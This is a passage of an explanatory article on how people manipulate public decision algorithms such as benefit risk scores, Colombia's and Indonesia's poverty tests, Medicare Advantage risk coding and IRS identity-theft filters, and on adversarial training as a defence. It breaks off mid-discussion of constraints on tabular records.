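# Adversarial robustness of public decision algorithms under continuing manipulation

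## What does it mean to manipulate a public decision algorithm?

A decision algorithm is a rule or trained model that turns a record about a person, a firm or a document into a decision or a flag for review. Tax authorities use such algorithms to choose which returns to hold, benefit agencies which claims to pay at once, and inspectorates whom to visit. Some are formulas written into law, some are points systems that officials drew up, and some are statistical models fitted to past cases. The people whom the records describe often supply much of the information in them.

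Manipulation means deliberately changing what the algorithm observes to get a more favorable decision, without changing what the agency wants to measure. An algorithm is robust to manipulation to the extent that its decisions stay correct when people do this and keep doing it after the agency responds.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, estimated annual losses to tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion in *Tax Fraud* (2026). In *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), it had estimated annual losses to fraud outside federal revenue at $233 billion to $521 billion. Neither range separates fraud that got past an algorithm from fraud that no algorithm screened.

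### One claim, step by step

In a hypothetical housing benefit program, a claimant applies online and the agency's computer assembles a record with six fields: the monthly earnings she declares, the earnings her employer reported to the tax office, her rent, how many months she has lived at the address, the age of the bank account she names, and how many other claims name that account.

The agency uses the rent to calculate the benefit and the other fields to calculate a risk score. A gap of more than $300 between declared and reported earnings adds 35 points, a bank account less than three months old adds 20, a tenancy shorter than six months adds 10, and an account that appears on another claim adds 40. Claims that score below the agency's threshold of 60 go straight to payment. For the rest, a caseworker asks for documents and decides.

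This claimant declared $900 where her employer reported $1,400, moved in two months ago and opened her account last week. Her score is 65, so her claim goes to review. If she had named an account she had held for years, her score would have been 45 and no one would have reviewed her claim, although her entitlement would have been the same.

The scoring system is a hand-written rule if officials chose the points by judgement, and a trained model if a computer calculated them from thousands of old claims that investigators had marked as fraudulent or legitimate. Those old claims are the model's training data.

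The system is vulnerable because no field records whether a claim is true, which is what the agency wants to know. Account age is only a proxy, meaning that it is easy to observe and has correlated with fraud in the past. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) argues that every system for telling people apart relies on proxies, including human caseworkers. Even a drink-driving test estimates impairment from the alcohol in someone's breath. The only alternative the paper sees is to stop telling people apart and use a lottery or a queue. Goodhart's law, a maxim from financial policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. Account age therefore sorts claims well only while few people choose their bank account to influence their score.

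### Four ways to change the outcome

The most obvious way to manipulate a public decision algorithm is to give it false information. A claimant might understate her earnings or leave a working partner off the form. This works best where the agency takes applicants at their word. GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* (2026) attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of losses to programmes that let applicants vouch for their own identity and eligibility during the COVID-19 pandemic.

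People can also make a real change that doesn't affect the quality being assessed. The standard example comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might be tempted to use it in admissions. Parents who know this can buy books that go unread, and the count will still be correct. The paper uses "gaming" only for changes like this, which are neither dishonest nor against the rules, so the term is narrower than "manipulation". Whether people misreport or make a real change depends partly on who supplies the information. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) points out that applicants can simply misreport information they supply themselves, whereas a test score from a third party costs money to change, for instance through expensive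 tuition.

Identity theft works differently because every field in the record can be accurate but describe someone other than the applicant. Checking declared earnings against an employer's report does not detect the theft if the thief has copied the victim's real earnings.

All of these act on one case at the moment of decision. When the algorithm is a trained model, manipulating a single case so that the model misjudges it is called evasion.

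Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data from which a model is trained or retrained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for this field, describes an attacker who inserts or modifies some of the training examples. In the housing scheme, a group might spend a year filing small, correct claims from new bank accounts. The agency records them as legitimate, and the next round of training lowers the points for new accounts. The group then files its false claims. This works only if the agency retrains on incoming cases. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) notes that someone who only uses a finished model cannot alter its parameters. The earliest poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues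 list come from computer security, and targeted software for recognising worms (2006) and spam (2008).

The list of four leaves out complete avoidance, which Bambauer and Zarsky count among the tactics. Someone who files no tax return, for example, gives the algorithm no return to score.

### Improvement and ordinary change

A student who learns that a test decides admission may respond by studying. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses this as its example of a response that the decision-maker should welcome, since the score rises because the knowledge did. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned the intuition into a definition. Let *f* be the decision rule and *Y* the true quality it is meant to predict. Then the improvement that the rule brings about is

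*I(f)* = (average *Y* after people respond to *f*) − (average *Y* before).

If *I(f)* is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, it encourages what they call gaming, where people change the prediction without changing the true outcome.

Manipulation is hard to identify because the same act can be gaming in one case and improvement in another. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more in order to get hired has improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but has gamed the filter if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. Her record looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whether contributing causes skill. It is also not enough to check whether the screening rule uses features that cause the quality it is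 meant to measure. A test score does not cause knowledge, but a test still encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise the score.

Some recent theory no longer sharply separates manipulation from improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that the link between a person's features and her chance of being qualified still holds after she changes those features, so one model covers both. That assumption may suit hiring or credit, but it suits benefit claims badly, because a claimant who hides $500 of earnings has not become $500 poorer. Inspections fall somewhere in between. A restaurant that replaces a faulty refrigerator because past faults raise its risk score does become safer.

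Records also change when nobody is trying to manipulate the algorithm. If a recession forces many tenants to move, for example, more of the honest claimants will have short tenancies, and scores will rise generally. Researchers call this concept drift, and it can be hard to tell from manipulation on a chart of average scores. One clue is whose records change. As Vorobeychik observes, only people who would otherwise have got the bad outcome have a reason to alter their records, so manipulation should mainly move cases from just above the threshold to just below it, while changes caused by drift need not be concentrated there.

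The term "manipulation" is not an accusation here. Miller and colleagues concede that calling one response good and another bad usually reflects the standpoint of whoever runs the system, and Bambauer and Zarsky treat the control people gain over how others judge them as a value to weigh against accuracy. The claimant who reads the rules and names her older bank account has broken no law, even though she has made the score less accurate.

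### Who does it, and with what

Whether an algorithm is robust depends on who is attacking it. An attacker model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can control. Defences depend on this description. In adversarial training, for example, engineers train the algorithm on the worst manipulated records that the specified attacker could produce.

People who manipulate a public decision algorithm usually want to receive a payment or avoid an inspection. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes the model give the answer he wants. They also list two other goals, disrupting the service for others and extracting private information.

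Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to submit cases and see the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between, such as someone who has read the housing scheme's published rules and knows which fields count but not how many points each one carries. Black-box access can still be very useful to an attacker. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe a hypothetical broker for government-backed loans who queries a risk model repeatedly until he works out its thresholds.

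An attacker's control varies by field. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on commercial financial records, assumes that an attacker can influence transaction details and self-reported fields but cannot freely rewrite credit-bureau records or an account's history. In the housing example, the claimant controls her declared earnings and her choice of account, and with a friendly landlord she might also control the rent and the length of the tenancy. She can't change the employer's report, so unless the employer colludes, her way to avoid those 35 points is to declare earnings close to the truth, which is what the agency wants.

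The people involved differ in all of these ways. An ordinary applicant has one case and perhaps one attempt a year, while intermediaries see many cases. GAO's *Tax Fraud Costs Up to $304 Billion Each Year* (2026) describes tax preparers who put inflated expenses or fake deductions on clients' returns, sometimes without the client knowing. A preparer with hundreds of clients can also compare which returns went through. GAO also reports that large criminal enterprises are often behind refund claims in stolen names. An enterprise that large can tolerate losing most of its cases and learn about the filter from each loss.

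Officials can manipulate data fields that outsiders cannot. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026), which covers federal programmes run by the states, has a category of "benevolent fraud" for staff who use inside knowledge to get ineligible people approved, for example by telling them what to falsify. It also warns that administrators may distort data such as population or poverty rates to increase their share under a funding formula. In the second case, the algorithm is a formula fixed in law or regulation, without machine learning, and the manipulator is a public body.

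### Counting errors when fraud is rare

Suppose the housing agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. The table compares an algorithm that flags 240 claims with a policy of paying every claim. A false selection is a legitimate claim that the system flags as suspect. Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the system catches.

| | Pay everyone | Flag 240 claims |
|---|---|---|
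| Fraudulent claims caught, of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| False selections, of 9,950 legitimate claims | 0 | 200 |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy (share of all claims judged correctly) | 99.5% | 97.9% |

The agency would score higher on accuracy if it checked nothing. Accuracy is just as poor a guide to manipulation. If 20 of the 40 people caught learn to change a field and slip under the threshold, recall halves to 40%, while accuracy only falls from 97.9% to 97.7%. However, the agency cannot calculate recall from flagged cases alone, since nobody has checked the other 9,760. It needs random audits, which are full checks of cases drawn by chance.

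Recall and false selections both depend on where the agency puts the threshold. To judge the ranking itself, Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks rare fraudulent cases above legitimate ones. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent (40 of 240 here, or 17%). A model that ranks every fraudulent case above every legitimate one scores 1. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.005 for the housing claims, so a PR-AUC means little unless that share is known. In their four datasets, the share of positive cases runs from 0.17% for card fraud to 20% for loan defaults. A PR-AUC of 0.2 would be forty times the chance score on the housing claims but no better than chance on the loans.

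### What is different about a public system

A benefit agency must pay everyone who meets the legal conditions, however odd their records look. It therefore cannot protect itself by rejecting doubtful applicants, as a bank can if it accepts losing some customers. Each of the 200 false selections is a person entitled to the money who now has to wait for it.

The agency also has to explain its decisions. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, who wrote as consultants to government, observe that public models are harder to protect because they must meet demands for transparency and accountability while facing users who may be hostile. A refusal normally comes with reasons, from which the next applicant can learn something about the rule, and conditions of entitlement are often public anyway. Bambauer and Zarsky find that US law makes manipulation easier in some areas and harder in others. Rules common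 in labour, credit and insurance law make it easier by requiring openness and forbidding the use of certain traits that people cannot change, although those traits would be among the hardest to manipulate. Rules in tax law and criminal investigation make it harder by compelling people to disclose truthful information.

Researchers disagree about how much disclosure helps people game a decision algorithm. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can do so in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They say the risk depends largely on how closely a proxy is tied to what should decide the case, and on how easily people can change the proxy. In the housing score, publishing the rule about bank accounts would make it useless within weeks, since anyone with an older account could name that one instead. Publishing the rule about earnings gaps would do less harm,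 because it would mostly prompt people to declare what their employer has already reported.

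## What happens to public decision rules once people manipulate them?

In 1997 Colombia's government gave local officials the exact formula behind its poverty score, and from the following year an unusual number of families scored just low enough to qualify for benefits. Interviewers for the Census of the Poor went door to door in poorer neighborhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling, earnings and family members. A computer program turned the answers into the score, a weighted average from 0 (poorest) to 100, and city dwellers with 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed its own data.

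In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. They found no reliable jump in the number of families at the cutoff score of 47 before 1998. After that, many more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew each year. Scores were distributed smoothly in national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where a low score brought no benefit, so a change in the economy probably doesn't explain the gap.

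The researchers recalculated each score from the recorded answers to find out how the scores had fallen. Most matched, so in most places someone had changed the answers rather than simply typing in a lower total. The researchers then looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded some 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor and data entry clerk. Households are unlikely to have arranged that by themselves.

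The 415,000 are about 2% of the records, but that isn't an estimate of how much manipulation there was. A search for copied answers misses anyone who varied them, and it may flag some honest families who live in similar conditions. Election data give better evidence about motive. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral races were closer, which fits the idea that politicians were trading low scores for votes.

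Disclosure probably wasn't the only cause. In the early years, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held many interviews shortly before elections. The public gradually learned that eligibility depended on the score, at around the same time that officials learned how to produce a low one. Both changes would lower scores, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Colombia later ran a second census, and Camacho and Conover cite research that found individuals manipulating that one too.

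### A formula that stayed secret

Indonesia uses a similar method but has never published its formula. Every three or four years, interviewers visit about 25 million households and record what they own. The government then uses a statistical formula to predict each household's income and gives benefits to those with low predicted incomes. The formula is a fitted model, though nobody trained it against manipulated records.

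For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues persuaded the government to vary the 2015 questionnaire at random across all 34 provinces. In some provinces interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the others how many rooms it had. A second pair of questions, on SIM cards and modern toilets, varied in the same way. Officials had held meetings in every village to explain that the census would determine who got benefits, so a household asked about its television had reason to think owning one might count against it, but the formula ignored all the added questions.

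About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about the same items. Reported television ownership was 1.7 percentage points lower in the provinces where the census had asked about it, a drop of about 15%, since 11% of households owned one. The other three questions had no detectable effect, and the television effect had disappeared a year later.

Banerjee and colleagues used sales figures to check whether people had stopped buying televisions or had only stopped reporting them. The figures came from a market research firm whose retailers cover 85 to 90% of the market. Sales would have had to fall by 61% for ownership to fall by 15% in six months, but they did not fall at all. At least 96% of the drop in reported ownership was therefore misreporting.

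Households may have lied about televisions rather than toilets because hiding a television was easier and helped them more. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that it would have raised many households' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television also fits under a tarpaulin, whereas an interviewer who walks through the house can count the rooms. They call this explanation speculative, but it matches the idea that people manipulate the fields where lying is easy and helps them a lot.

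The experiment is good evidence that asset questions do little to change what people buy. It is weaker evidence that the score was accurate, because it relied on what people reported in a later survey that did not affect their benefits. Nobody measured how many households hid a television from the census interviewer. Without the statistical controls, the television result is no longer significant after a correction for testing four questions at once.

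The Colombian evidence points mainly to officials who could alter thousands of records, while the Indonesian experiment looked only at households answering questions about themselves. The difference between the two results therefore cannot be attributed to secrecy alone.

### Paying insurers by diagnosis

In the US, some very large companies have a reason to raise a score. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older and disabled people, pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member of a Medicare Advantage plan. The sum depends on a risk score, which Medicare calculates from the member's demographic details and the diagnoses the insurer submits. In 2022, an insurer typically received $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, or $11,630 if it also reported vascular disease.

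The formula is a regression fitted to the records of people in traditional Medicare, where doctors mostly bill by procedure and have little reason to write down every diagnosis. Insurers have a strong reason to record them all, so Medicare estimates the weights from sparse records and then applies them to much fuller ones.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, calls the resulting gap "coding intensity", the percentage by which members' risk scores exceed those of similar people in traditional Medicare. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates the gap at 17% in 2023 and 14% in 2024, and projects 10% for 2026. By law, Medicare cuts every private plan's scores by at least 5.9%, which would still leave the 2026 scores about 4% higher (1.10 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.04). That 4% is worth $22 billion in 2026, and the total from 2007 to 2026 is $233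 billion.

Some of this is legitimate correction, as when an insurer records a real illness that a busy doctor left out. MedPAC lists fuller documentation and fraudulent diagnoses among the causes and says the data often don't let it separate them. One disputed method is the chart review, in which an insurer searches old medical records for more diagnoses. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* finds that these reviews add diagnoses that appear on no record of a physician visit, and that they raise payments for one in six members.

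The size of the gap is also disputed. *MedPAC - with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which Medicare's leaders estimated the gap at only 1.5 to 2%. MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally ill on average, so if private plans attract sicker people, its estimate is too high. As some evidence for the assumption, MedPAC cites a study of laboratory data that found obesity, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease no more common in private plans, although diabetes was more common. It also cites independent estimates of 17.4% and 18.6% for 2021, slightly above its own.

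Medicare has responded in two ways. The first is the flat cut, which began at 3.41% in 2010 and reached 5.9% in 2018. It worked for a while, but Correa and Patil point out in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* that the overpayment left after the cut rose from about 4% in 2018 and 2019 to about 10% by 2022, as insurers got better at finding diagnoses.

The second response is to stop paying for diagnoses that insurers report suspiciously often. Insurers with the most intensive coding had reported angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare, and Medicare removed it from the formula. Private plans also reported fewer cases of uncomplicated diabetes and many more of diabetes with complications. Medicare now gives all three categories of diabetes the same weight, so insurers gain nothing by reporting a more severe one.

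The latest revision, V28, took effect in stages from 2024 to 2026. *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk model implementation* (Johnson, 2026) compared both formulas on 2024 scores. The coding gap with traditional Medicare was 18% under the old formula and 9% under V28. Insurers that had coded more than 25% above traditional Medicare saw their scores drop by an average of 23 percentage points, while those that had coded below it saw very little change. V28 counted for only a third of the payment in 2024, but payments would have been $10 billion higher under the old formula alone.

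However, the 2024 scores use diagnoses from 2023, before V28 had affected any payment, so the comparison mostly shows how the new formula scores records that insurers made under the old one. MedPAC's projection for 2026 doesn't explicitly model how insurers will respond either, and MedPAC found that coding differences grew faster than usual during an earlier revision. According to Correa and Patil, companies already sell training and specialized AI software for V28. Medicare has proposed that, starting in 2027, it ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that have no link to a visit, and it expects this to save $7.1 billion that year.

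### Filters for stolen identities

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 76 filters for the 2025 filing season to catch tax returns that claim refunds in stolen names. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined the filters in *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026).

Each filter is a set of criteria based on known and potential thefts. The IRS revises the criteria and their minimum dollar amounts as schemes change. TIGTA mentions no adversarial training, but 18 of the IRS's 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud were in operation in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of those produce a risk score or a recommendation that an official then reviews.

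When a filter selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and checks the return against other data. If the data confirm who filed it, the agency releases the return without contacting anyone. Otherwise it sends a letter, and the taxpayer has to prove her identity online, by phone, by mail or in person. If she can't, or if she says the return isn't hers, the IRS removes it from processing and marks her account.

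| | 2024 | 2025, to November | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns selected | 4.4 million | 3.0 million | 7.5 million |
| Refunds claimed on them | $42.5 billion | $39.6 billion | $82.1 billion |
| Confirmed identity thefts | 185,000 | 144,000 | 329,000 |
| Revenue protected | $4.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.0 billion |

*TIGTA rounded the figures, so the totals may not add up.*

Confirmed thefts make up only 4.4% of the selections, but many of the other returns were unresolved. For 2024, TIGTA reports that 2.4 million of the 4.4 million selected returns were legitimate. Another 185,000 were confirmed thefts, which leaves roughly 1.8 million that the IRS had neither cleared nor confirmed as thefts.

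Some of these were still under review when the thefts were counted in late December 2024. Others probably belong to people who never answered the letter. A thief has good reason not to reply, but an honest filer may have moved or mistaken the letter for a scam. TIGTA doesn't say how many of each there are. The share of 2024 selections that were thefts could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if every open case was honest, to about 45%, if every one was a theft. That range is too wide to show how precise the filters are, and without random audits their recall is unknown too.

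The share of selections that turned out to be legitimate averaged 59% from 2018 to 2022, ranging from 47% to 63%, then fell to 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. Both later figures are within the earlier range, so the decline may be ordinary variation.

### What one filter change did

TIGTA describes one case in which the IRS noticed more fraud among returns with a certain characteristic, which is redacted in the published audit. These returns had been exempt from some of the filters, and the IRS ended the exemption for 2024.

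| | 2023 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns selected | 78,000 | 263,000 | 185,000 |
| Share that were legitimate | 22% | 50% | 62% of the added returns |
| False selections | about 17,000 | 131,500 | about 114,000 |
| Remaining selections | about 61,000 | 131,500 | about 71,000 |

TIGTA reports the first two rows for each year, and the other rows are calculated from them. From 2023 to 2024, the share of held returns that were legitimate slightly more than doubled, but the number of honest people affected rose almost eightfold. The ratio of legitimate returns to the rest was about 0.3 among returns held in 2023 and 1.6 among the additional returns held in 2024.

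The remaining selections are not all confirmed thefts, because they include every return the IRS had not yet cleared. If they were all thefts, that many false selections might be justified. Across all the filters in 2024, however, the agency had confirmed theft in only about 9% of the returns it had not cleared. If the same were true here, the change would have produced about 6,500 more confirmed thefts, with about 17 false selections for each. The real figures could be well above or below these.

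Two other things make the years hard to compare. TIGTA took both sets of figures in early 2025, which gave the IRS an extra year to work through the 2023 returns, so the 50% could still rise. The number of returns with the characteristic may also have grown, so some of the extra selections might have happened without the change.

### Where the filters get their information

The IRS also learns about new schemes from state tax agencies, financial companies and the tax industry, which share alerts with it through a partnership called the Information Security Analysis Center. The agency received 312 alerts in fiscal 2025, up to August, and acted on 94 of them, for example by adjusting a filter or looking into particular accounts. In June 2024, alerts from one state led the IRS to add filters aimed at tax preparers. It also updated filters for two tax credits and for high-income tax withholding.

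The amounts are small so far compared with the $4.2 billion that the IRS protected in calendar 2024. In fiscal 2024 the alerts led the agency to stop $9.2 million in refunds on confirmed thefts and to identify another $49.3 million on returns that might be thefts. But a new filter prompted by an alert may also stop thefts in later years, and the agency estimates the total since 2017 at $277.7 million.

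A bigger weakness is that some of the best evidence arrives too late. Filing season usually opens in January, and employers must report wages by January 31, but payers of pensions and gambling winnings have until March 31. Someone can therefore invent a pension, claim that the payer withheld too much tax from it, and ask for a refund before the IRS has any records to check the claim against.

By April 15, 2024, about 20 million returns had reported pension or similar retirement income. The IRS had no matching report for 15 million of them when they came in, and those returns claimed over $46 billion in refunds. It also had no matching report for 1 million of the 1.3 million returns with gambling winnings. Most of these claims were presumably honest. The IRS estimates that earlier deadlines for these reports would protect another $944 million over ten years. Changing the deadlines requires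 legislation, which TIGTA recommended that the IRS request. The IRS agreed and, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds but needs data earlier*, had already submitted similar proposals.

### What honest filers bear

The 2.4 million false selections in 2024 were about 1.4% of all individual returns filed. The agency resolved 955,000 selections in 2024 and 2025 without sending a notice, and a weekly review releases returns that look unlikely to be thefts. It still sent 3.7 million letters in 2024 and 2.8 million in the first eleven months of 2025.

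The measured wait depends on when counting starts. TIGTA found that the IRS posted returns from 2023 and 2024 an average of 13 days after taxpayers proved their identity. It did not examine how long it took people to reach that point. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent watchdog office inside the IRS, reports that the agency flagged about 2.1 million returns in the 2025 season and typically took several months to resolve them. Much of the delay may therefore come before taxpayers prove their identity.

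In its defense, the IRS argues that letting a thief's return through is worse. The victim's case then takes about 18 months to resolve by the agency's own account, and about 20 months by the Advocate's. In fiscal 2023, 69% of these victims had incomes at or below 250% of the federal poverty level. The Center Square reported that the backlog grew from about 387,000 cases at the end of the 2025 season to more than 500,000 a year later.

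For any one person, a letter is clearly better than an 18-month case, but the effect on total waiting time is less clear. If each of the 185,000 thefts confirmed in 2024 would otherwise have delayed its victim by 18 months, the filters prevented 3.3 million months of waiting. Delaying 2.4 million honest filers by about six weeks each would add the same amount, so if the average false selection takes longer than that, the filters cause more waiting than they prevent. This comparison leaves out the $4.2 billion the filters protected and any thefts among the open cases, so it isn't an argument for switching them off, but it does suggest that the agency should measure the whole delay and not only the last 13 days.

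### Who moved first, and who paid

| | Who manipulated | How quickly | What the agency changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Mainly local officials, on the evidence of copied answers | Within about a year of getting the formula | Ran a second census |
| Indonesia | Households hiding televisions | Within six months, and gone a year later | Nothing in response; the formula was already secret |
| Medicare Advantage | Some insurers, mixed with honest record-keeping | Over several years | Cut all scores, then removed or equalized diagnoses |
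| IRS filters | Identity thieves | Not measured | Widened filters and added new ones |

Colombian officials began manipulating sooner than the better-funded American insurers. The officials could change the answers themselves, while an insurer needs a medical chart or an examination to support each new diagnosis. The insurers' gains were much larger and lasted longer. In Indonesia, each household could change only its own answers, and the effect was small and brief.

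The responses differ in how many honest participants they penalize. Medicare's flat cut reduces payments to every insurer, including those that don't inflate their scores. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding was below the level that the cut assumes. V28 does better because Medicare can compare how often insurers report each diagnosis with how often it appears in traditional Medicare, and target the ones that insurers report too often. The IRS can make a similar comparison for wages once employers have reported them, but for most pensions in 2024 it had nothing to compare with the return when it arrived.

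## How does adversarial training work on case records?

Medicare and the IRS mostly changed their rules after people had found ways around them. Adversarial training is meant to prepare a model for some manipulation in advance, by training it on old cases that a computer has altered as a manipulator might. No public evidence shows that any of the systems described so far uses it. The methods come from research on spam, images, loans and card payments, and they apply only to trained models, not to hand-written points systems.

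### From spam to pictures

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains a fixed amount if a message gets through, but loses something for each field he changes. He looks for the changes that will get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if he would lose less than he gains. The filter's designers work out these changes and adjust the filter to account for them. This requires each side to know the other's gains and losses. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess.

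Ten years later, much of the research had moved to images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied pictures that a model misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice. They argued that tiny changes to many pixels add up if each one pushes the score in the same direction. One of their networks misread 89.4% of handwritten digits altered in this way, while a network of the same kind trained on altered digits misread 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise instead still misread 86% to 90%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the computer has to search for harmful ones.

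### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the idea as a single problem, which most later work uses:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

- *x* is a record, written as a list of numbers, and *y* is its correct label, such as "fraudulent".
- *θ* is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
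- *δ* is a change to the record, and *S* is the set of changes that the attacker can make. The limit on their size is the manipulation budget.
- *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets further from *y*.

The maximum finds the most damaging permitted change to each record, and the minimum finds the parameters for which those changes do the least damage on average. Ordinary training is the special case where *S* contains only "no change".

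If the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack can fool the model. This guarantee covers only changes in *S*, and it depends on the computer finding the worst one, which is hard to confirm with a neural network. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching about the same loss. This suggests the search rarely misses a much worse change, at least for images.

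### One training step

For a neural network that detects fraud, one step of training goes roughly like this:

1. Take a batch of old cases, and leave the legitimate ones as they are.
2. For each fraudulent case, calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each field.
3. Move the fields slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the budget, move the record back to the nearest permitted one. This correction is called projection.
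4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered fraudulent cases and the unaltered legitimate ones.

The computer attacks the next batch using the updated model, so the altered cases keep pace with the defense.

Mądry and colleagues alter every training example, but in fraud detection it makes more sense to alter only the fraudulent ones. An honest claimant may name an older bank account to avoid a review, but this correctly lowers her fraud score. Training against changes that make honest claims look fraudulent would reduce accuracy to prevent something hardly anyone would do.

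The search slows training. *DeepTrust* (2025), which adapts the method to records of yes/no fields, points out that each update requires several passes through the model. With ten search steps, the computer calculates about eleven gradients per update instead of one.

### A case that can be worked out by hand

If a model's score is linear, an agency can find the worst change without a search. Suppose the housing agency from the earlier example trains a model on two fields, how new the claimant's bank account is and how much the agency has overpaid her according to its own files. Each field is scaled from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each field by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the intercept, and flags the claim if the total is above zero.

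If the claimant changes a field by *δ*, the score changes by the field's weight times *δ*. If she can change it by at most *ε* in either direction, the most she can take off the score is *ε* times the absolute value of the weight. She can do this separately for each field she controls, so the reductions add up:

worst-case score = ordinary score − *ε* × (sum of the absolute weights on the fields she controls)

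Goodfellow and colleagues derive the same result for an attacker who can change every field.

In this example, a model has an intercept of −1 and weights of 2 on account newness and 1 on past overpayments. A fraudulent claim with the record (0.5, 0.5) ordinarily scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the model flags it. The claimant can choose another bank account but can't edit the agency's files, so she can change only account newness. With a budget of 0.3, she can lower the score to 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 and avoid being flagged.

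If the weights are 1 and 2 instead, the ordinary score is still 0.5, but the worst-case score is 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2, so the claim stays flagged. An agency that looked only at the unaltered record would have no reason to prefer either model.

In logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear score, a fraudulent case raises each weight in proportion to the value of that field. The unaltered record (0.5, 0.5) raises both weights equally. Adversarial training instead uses the worst altered version under the original weights, (0.2, 0.5), which raises the weight on past overpayments two and a half times as much as the other weight. Legitimate cases lower the weights in proportion to their unaltered values. If those values are similar in the two fields, training finds the safer weights by gradually moving weight from the field that the claimant controls to the one she doesn't.

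The formula resembles a common technique that keeps a model simple by penalizing large weights during training. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the ordinary penalty applies however well the model is doing, while the adversarial one shrinks for cases far from the threshold. A fraudulent claim with a score of 5 would still score 4.4 after the worst change to account newness, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. However, if a model already fits its data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

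### When the record is a form

A limit on distance makes some sense for images, where every pixel measures the same kind of thing, but less for forms, whose fields measure different things. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a payment record with two fields, the amount and the device that sent it. It isn't clear whether changing $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or how far an Android phone is from an iPhone. It also isn't clear why a bank should care only about small changes, when a thief who gets $2,000 past the detector does more harm than one who gets $201 past it.

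Categories are the most obvious problem. Neural networks usually represent a category as a set of columns, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. An attack designed for images changes every column a little, which can produce a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that such an attack on computer network records put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1. A version of the attack with validity rules kept the categories intact and took little extra time.

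Fields may also be linked by arithmetic. In the loan data that Zeng and colleagues use, the monthly instalment has to follow from the loan amount *A*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

instalment = *A* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1)

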